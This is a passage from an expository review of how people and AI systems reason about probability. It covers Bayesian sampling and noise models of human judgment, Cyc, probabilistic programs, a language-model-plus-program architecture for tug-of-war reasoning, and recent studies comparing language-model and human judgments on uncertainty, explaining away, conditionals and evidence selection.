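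People's judgments show a similar pattern. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. If people believe the true share is 60% and draw ten samples for each question, the formula gives averages of 58% and 75%. I chose the 60% share and the ten samples to match the data, so the agreement only shows that the model can produce an effect of this size.

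The theory also offers an explanation for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together more likely than one of them alone. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that Linda, a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for combinations. If an event has a probability of 0.2 and its combination with another has 0.15, five draws for the first and two for the second give average estimates of 0.29 and 0.33. This explains the mistake when the two probabilities are close. The 85% rate probably also depends on how the description of Linda influences which cases come to mind.

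### Testing the sampler against noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained many of these findings in 2014 with a different theory. In their model, people count remembered cases without using a prior, but misread each case with probability d. The average estimate for an event with probability p is then (1 − 2d) × p + d. With d = 1/7, this equals the Bayesian sampler's average estimate with five draws and β = 1, so the two theories cannot be distinguished by average estimates for simple events.

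The sampler theory and the noise theory predict different estimates of conditional probabilities. Suppose one day in five is icy, and there is frost on exactly those days. On the sampler theory, a person who wonders how likely frost is on an icy day imagines five icy days, finds frost on all of them, and says 6/7, or 0.86. On the noise theory, she looks through all her remembered days and misreads ice and frost, each independently, one time in seven. She takes 0.2 × 5/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, of the days to be icy. She takes a day to have both ice and frost if it has both and she reads both correctly, or if it has neither and she misreads both, which happens on 0.2 × (6/7)² + 0.8 × (1/7)², or 0.16, of the days. Her answer is 0.16/0.29, or about 0.57.

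Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments on such judgments and found that the Bayesian sampler predicted the averages better, in both pattern and size. The spread of individual answers gave less clear evidence, because the best-fitting theory depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people draw. The sampler also predicts that a person's repeated answers to the same question vary most when they average around 0.5. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Joakim Sundh and colleagues on this relationship. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, extended the theory to choices, confidence and response times.

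A pull towards 0.5 would also explain why people in the selection task overestimate the low probabilities they are told, which the rarity assumption does not explain. However, the generic prior conflicts with that assumption, because if most of the properties people talk about are rare, a good prior should pull estimates down. When a probability of 0.1 is estimated from five draws, the pull towards 0.5 raises the average squared error from 0.018 to 0.022.

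### The model behind the samples

Sampling is the most developed answer to the 2001 question proposed in these years, and the only one with an algorithm and quantitative tests. It explains how a mind could get from a model of the world to a few plausible cases and rough probabilities in a reasonable time. But the tests concern judgments about things like the weather, where the question already includes the relevant events, so they do not show that people think of a flat battery, or a quarrel between friends, by sampling.

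Sampling also doesn't explain where the model comes from. John thinks of a quarrel more often than a jammed lock only because quarrels are already more plausible in his model, and he can't sample an explanation that his model doesn't contain. Griffiths had listed this in 2009 among the challenges for Bayesian theories, which have to explain where people's prior knowledge comes from and how they arrive at hypotheses they have never considered.

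## Logic, probability and language models in machine commonsense, 2015 to 2026

To understand why Peter changed the locks, a machine needs knowledge of locks, keys and quarrels. Researchers have tried to supply such knowledge by writing it down as logical rules, building probabilistic models of particular topics, and training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. By 2026 the networks answered everyday questions far better than the other two approaches. Their success does not settle whether Oaksford and Chater are right about how people reason, because a machine could reason well in a way that no person does.

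### Cyc and the assessment of 2015

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. His staff in Texas entered rules in a logical language, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. It took far more of both, and his staff were still adding rules decades later.

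Lenat gave up on keeping the whole store of knowledge consistent. He divided it into contexts called microtheories and required consistency only within each. Vampires do not exist in the context of everyday biology, but Dracula is a vampire in the context of the novel. This resembles the dappled mind that Oaksford and Chater later proposed, and it leaves the same gap, because the system still needs a way to pick the right context for a given question.

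Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus reviewed the field in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They opened with questions so easy that nobody writes the answers down, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. They also described the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer finds his horse's severed head in his bed, and viewers understand at once that he could be killed next.

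In their view, researchers understood reasoning about categories, time and a few other subjects fairly well but had made slow progress on the rest. They saw some value in logical analysis, hand-built knowledge bases like Cyc, mining the web for facts and collecting facts from volunteers, but thought none of these would be enough alone. It was hard to judge how well Cyc worked because outsiders had published so few evaluations.

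Cyc has one advantage over later systems, in that a person can trace any of its conclusions back to the rules behind it. Its weakness, as Oaksford and Chater predicted, is that nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. A rule about horses' heads, for example, would not help with changed locks.

### Programs that contain chance

Explicit probabilistic models also depend on a person to write them. Today they are often probabilistic programs, computer programs that make random choices, so each run produces one way things might have gone. To reason from evidence, the computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that disagree with the evidence, and counts what happens in the rest.

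A favourite example is tug-of-war. Suppose half of all athletes are strong, and each athlete slacks in one match out of five. A strong athlete pulls with a force of 2 and a weak one with a force of 1, and slacking halves an athlete's force. In 1,000 runs of a match between Kim and Lee, Kim wins about 290 times and is strong in about 250 of those, so someone who hears that Kim won should think it 86% likely that Kim is strong. If that person then learns that Lee was slacking, only about 130 runs fit the evidence. Kim is strong in about 90 of them, so the probability falls to 69%.

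The program revises its conclusion exactly as probability theory requires, but it has no variable for a sore shoulder or muddy ground. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the general limit of Bayesian psychology. Bayesian programs have predicted people's judgments about physics, causes and other people's intentions, but each works only for the variables that a researcher put into it.

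### Learning from text

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. Knowing something about locks helps predict how a story about changed locks continues, and the network comes to encode a great deal of such knowledge during training. Developers then train it further to answer questions.

A language model's basic output is the conditional probability of words, not of the events they describe, so this output alone doesn't make it a probabilistic reasoner of the kind Oaksford and Chater describe. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked four language models how likely certain outcomes were and compared the answers with the probabilities the same models gave to the corresponding sentences. The correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.19.

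Language models handle relevance very differently from Cyc, which searches a list of beliefs. In a language model, numerical weights learned in training determine how strongly each word in the prompt affects the processing of the others. Oaksford and Chater had complained that logical systems, unlike people, slow down as they learn more. Language models avoid this problem because the computation needed to process a word does not grow with the number of facts stored in the weights.

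New information becomes part of a language model's prompt. If a user adds that John had rung about stolen keys, this changes the probabilities of all the text that follows. The change is usually sensible, but no rule guarantees it.

The three approaches compare as follows.

| | Hand-written logic | Explicit probabilistic model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Staff write rules | A researcher chooses the variables and causes | Training on text |
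| Finding what is relevant | Staff define contexts and search methods | The researcher decides in advance | Weights learned in training |
| Revising a conclusion | Only for exceptions that someone wrote down | By the rules of probability | Through new words in the prompt, with no fixed rule |
| Main cost | Decades of writing, and slow consistency checks | A new model for each topic, and slow inference from rare evidence | Very expensive training, then cheap answers |
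| Guarantee | Conclusions follow from the rules | Probabilities are coherent within the model | None |

The last row shows where formal logic is used now. Mathematicians use proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before. A language model can search for a proof, which takes knowledge and judgement, and the checker then guarantees that the proof is valid.

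Logic suits mathematics because mathematical premises have no exceptions. Monotonicity makes logic a poor account of inferences about Tweety, but it is an advantage in mathematics because no later discovery can overturn a correct proof. A proof guarantees only the formal statement, though, and a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

### A language model that writes small programs

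Wong and colleagues combined two of the approaches. A language model finds the relevant knowledge, which researchers previously had to supply by hand. A probabilistic program then draws the conclusions, because a language model isn't guaranteed to draw them correctly. They call the combination a model synthesis architecture and propose it as a theory of how people think.

Let τ be a problem, K everything the reasoner knows, and A the answer. Ideally the reasoner would calculate P(A | τ, K), but that would involve all of her beliefs. The proposal is that she selects a small part of K, uses it to build a model M for this one occasion, and calculates P(A | M) instead. The answer is then coherent within M, though not necessarily with everything else she believes.

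The system works through five steps. In one of its problems, Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on.

1. The language model translates each observation and question into a line of code. The code for Kay's injury refers to a function, "pulled a muscle in this match", that does not exist yet.
2. The language model writes a description in plain English of what matters and how. It includes the point that an injury is rare and weakens an athlete in later matches only.
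3. Along with the description, it lists which quantities depend on which others. It does steps 2 and 3 eight times, scores the results, and keeps the best.
4. It turns the description into a full program that defines every function the code refers to. The only test at this point is whether the program runs.
5. The computer runs the program repeatedly, keeps the runs that match the evidence, and reads off the answers.

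In the program for Kay, the language model set the chance of such an injury at 5% per match and made an injured athlete's strength 30% lower in later matches. If Kay has a strength of 60 and pulls with 80% effort, the force is 48 before the injury and about 34 after it, so Kay would lose to an opponent who pulls with a force of 40. Because the injury is rare, the program is also slow. Only one run in 20 includes the injury, and if Kay wins half of those, only one run in 40 fits the evidence. Collecting 500 usable runs would take about 20,000 attempts.

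Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. After each story, people answered eight connected questions about how strong the athletes were, how much effort they made (or, in the biathlon, how well they shot), and who would win a new match. They gave five answers to each question to show how unsure they were. In one experiment, 78 people read descriptions that explained how strength and effort determine the result. In another, 80 people read shorter descriptions and had to fill in the connections themselves.

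A further experiment came closest to everyday reasoning. Twenty people acted as sports commentators and added details that would change their own predictions, such as an energy drink, a sleepless night or a first-ever race. Another 20 people judged nine stories with such details. No researcher could have written a program for these details in advance, because nobody knew what the commentators would add.

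In all three experiments, the programs' answers generally resembled people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers resembled the other half's. When the story included the details, the programs did about as well as programs the researchers had written by hand. Wong and colleagues also put the questions directly to Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that wrote the programs, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its answers were less like people's than the programs' answers were, especially for canoe racing and for the commentators' details, though not for the biathlon.

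The language model alone gave surprising results too much weight. In one canoeing story, an athlete who was often on the winning side lost once to a team that included a weaker rival. People still judged the rival weaker than average, but the language model switched to rating the rival as strong and predicted that the rival's team would win next time. The program treated the upset as one result among several, because it allowed for an athlete having a bad day.

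These results are encouraging, but the tests were narrow. The researchers showed the language model sample programs for other sports, and it mostly rearranged their parts. It could not handle injuries that matter only after a certain match until they added a function for representing before and after. They also chose the nine commentaries from 81, keeping only single sentences about one athlete and one fact, so the stories were less open-ended than real life. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better on these questions and to write better programs. They did not test which improvement would matter more.

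### How sure people are, and how sure machines are

Other studies have compared people and language models directly, but none of those described below includes the strongest public models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Their findings about machines may therefore already be out of date, though their findings about people will last longer.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied everyday inferences that are likely or unlikely without being certain. For instance, people read that a drought occurred in a region, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. The researchers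 also collected 30 ratings per item from each of eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. For items in between, where people's answers were spread widely, the models rarely gave a middling rating. GPT-5 did so more often than the others, but even it seldom chose values near 50. On a sample of 30 items, more reasoning effort did not significantly change any model's typical rating. Pooling all eight models brought the spread of answers closer to people's but did not match it.

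Gemini 3's ratings also varied less than people's on every item. This means less than it seems to, because thirty people answer a question about droughts from different experiences, while thirty answers from one network are more like one person answering thirty times. The model's avoidance of the middle of the scale is harder to explain away, since people as a group used it readily.

A model can be too sure of each answer and still keep its answers consistent with one another. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested consistency using earlier judgments by Americans of how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states and combinations of states, made shortly before the 2020 presidential election. For each of 553 participants, the researchers had GPT-5 answer the same 78 questions in the role of someone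 of the same age, sex, education and home state. They let it see only its last seven answers, to roughly match human memory.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when a state's two probabilities should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| "Both" judged likelier than one of its parts | 58.5% of judgments | 18.8% |
| "Either" judged less likely than one of its parts | 57.5% of judgments | 18.7% |
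| Share of "both" errors in which it beat each of the parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 was clearly more coherent than people. It had presumably learned from its training text who won in 2020, but it was not just repeating the result, because on average it rated Trump more likely to win Georgia, which he lost.

Across the 553 runs, GPT-5's remaining errors about "both" and "either" rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97, while in people the two kinds of error were unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues connect this with an early quantum model of judgement, in which thinking about one event changes a person's state of mind when they consider the next. They add that the link may be an accident of GPT-5's low error rates.

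There is a simpler, arithmetical explanation. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. Suppose it put his chance of winning both at 70%, which is two points too high because winning both can't be likelier than winning Ohio. The correct formula for "either" then gives 91 + 68 − 70 = 89%, which is two points too low because winning either can't be less likely than winning Missouri. A system that follows this formula will make the two mistakes together or not at all, however it estimates "both".

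### Open and closed worlds

Explaining away is a good test of whether a reasoner treats two causes as competing explanations for the same effect. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a task that 48 students had done in a 2017 experiment. Participants learned, for example, that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They then judged how likely one of these three conditions was, given some of the others. The rank correlations with the students' answers were 0.39 for GPT-3.5, 0.66 for GPT-4o, 0.68 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.76 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

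The students departed from a simple causal network in two ways. When they knew that the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present lowered their confidence in the other only a little. When they knew nothing about the effect, they thought one cause more likely if the other was present, although the instructions gave no link between them. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini treated the causes as independent, answering about 50 whether or not the other cause was present.

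Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most explained away much more strongly than people did. Replacing the variables' names with random character strings and adding irrelevant sentences barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro but disrupted smaller models. The smaller models were usually more stable when they reasoned step by step.

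The researchers suggest that the models follow the stated rules more strictly, while people allow for causes that nobody mentioned. To measure this, they used the noisy-OR rule with an added background probability that the effect occurs without either cause. It is easy to calculate how this background probability changes explaining away, for example when each cause is present half the time.

| Strength of each cause | Background probability | Probability of one cause, given the effect, if the other is absent | The same, if the other is present | Drop |
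|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The students' drop was about 0.1. Such weak explaining away need not be a mistake, because a person who thinks that societies become mobile for many reasons should not change her mind much about religion when she hears about urbanization. Stenning and van Lambalgen, like Oaksford and Chater, had assumed that once people have built a small model of a problem, they close the world, treating what the model leaves out as false. In this experiment the students seem to have left the world partly open, while the language models closed it.

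The students' tendency to link unrelated causes needs another explanation. The 2025 study fitted a sampling model to the answers. The model starts from a state in which everything is present, or everything is absent, and changes it step by step. A reasoner who stops after a few steps is still close to the starting state, so the causes still seem linked. The best fit was about four steps for the students and more than 25 for every language model. This supports the idea that people reason from a few samples, and suggests that the language models do something else.

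### Socks and televisions

"If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds wrong to most people, like the conditional about Ann's green coat and her car, although the TV probably will be working. Orth and colleagues tested whether language models also respond to relevance, using 144 conditionals and human ratings that Skovgaard-Olsen and his co-workers had collected. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's ratings averaged about 69 when the antecedent supported the consequent and about 25 when it was irrelevant.

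All four language models rated the supported conditionals highest, but less clearly. Their average ratings for these were 51 for Llama 3.1 8B, 54 for Llama 3.1 70B, 56 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 66 for Qwen 2.5 72B. With a plain question, Llama 70B's ratings depended almost entirely on conditional probability, rising by 6.5 points for every ten points of probability. Relevance had no significant effect on them until the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. All four models date from 2024.

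Language models therefore do not yet help to decide why relevance matters to people. A network could learn from the same sentences either that speakers do not mention irrelevant socks or that "if" means there is a connection.

### Choosing evidence

In the selection task, people have to choose evidence as well as interpret it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated choosing from interpreting with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked in each round, and then names the biased button. If the first press of button A shows red, the probability that A is biased rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If it shows green, the probability falls to about 0.06.

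Fifty people and a broad set of language models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the game. People found the biased button in about 61% of games, and GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well. The best quarter of the people did about seven percentage points better.

The researchers then calculated how well each player would have done with the same button presses and a perfect final guess. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions, and those of the best models were at least as good as people's. It did little to improve their choice of buttons, and skilled people chose much better than any model. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a conference paper on the same task, also reports that activity inside one network tracks the beliefs implied by the researchers' model of its behaviour.

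It is unclear whether the gap will last, since GPT-5 mini was small even for its generation. For the study of people, the finding supports Oaksford and Chater's view of the selection task. Choosing what to look at is a separate skill, and a reasoner can draw conclusions well without it.

### Coffee, stew and what people do

Pickering and Chater argued in 1995 that nobody would ever be able to describe a mechanism for knowledge-rich thought. Language models are mechanisms that can do a great deal of such thought, so the strong form of that claim is now hard to defend. Chater and Oaksford's milder hope in 2001, that neural networks might be worth exploring, has held up much better. But a working network does not yet explain how such thought works, because its developers can inspect every weight and still cannot say in general why one fact influences an answer and another does not.

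Training also makes a language model doubtful evidence for probability theory. The training text includes textbooks on probability and logic, and papers about the Linda problem and Wason's card task. If GPT-5 gives coherent answers, it may have learned from these sources what coherent answers look like. If coherence is the mark of a probabilistic reasoner, the data on the 2020 election make GPT-5 a better example than people are.

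People's behaviour provides more direct evidence. Kamath and colleagues take their participants' graded ratings as support for Oaksford and Chater, but anyone who has to answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is likely to give graded answers. The sports experiments are stronger evidence because a single small program had to predict eight connected judgments. Their results fit Oaksford and Chater's later view that the mind builds a small, consistent model for the occasion. However, the experiments compared this approach only with language models on their own, and not with Johnson-Laird's mental models or a logic program.

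Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, took a less flattering view of people. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Of the people asked, 79% said the coffee would get colder rather than warmer. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said colder. Overall, people chose the right ending 71% of the time. When a second group of 70 people saw some scenes again, they tended to repeat their mistakes and could give reasons for them.

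Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning is largely pattern matching, in which a whole scene calls up a familiar outcome. An abstract model of heat would treat coffee and stew alike. A defender of Chater and Oaksford could answer that the participants were guessing at the most plausible story. Nobody would mention the stove unless it mattered, and stew goes on stoves, whereas coffee on a table is usually in a cup. The answer for stew would then be a reasonable inference from world knowledge about a badly described situation. This defence works less well for another of Studdiford and Lupyan's results. People were better at judging directions from Milwaukee than from a painting, although turning round changes neither, and no assumption about what the speaker meant seems to explain the difference.

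They also examined the networks' attention heads, the components that control how much the words of a text affect one another. They identified the heads that responded most to changes in content, such as from a painting to a mountain, and the heads that responded most to changes in structure, such as from north to south. In the network Gemma 4 12B, switching off the content heads quickly made the answers stop resembling people's, while switching off the structure heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random.

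This is good evidence about why some networks answer as people do. It supports conclusions about people only to the extent that the networks resemble them, and that resemblance weakens as the networks improve. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 chose the right ending 90% and 87% of the time, but matched people's answers less closely because they avoided mistakes that people make. Gemma 4 12B, which predicted people's answers best, was right only 61% of the time.
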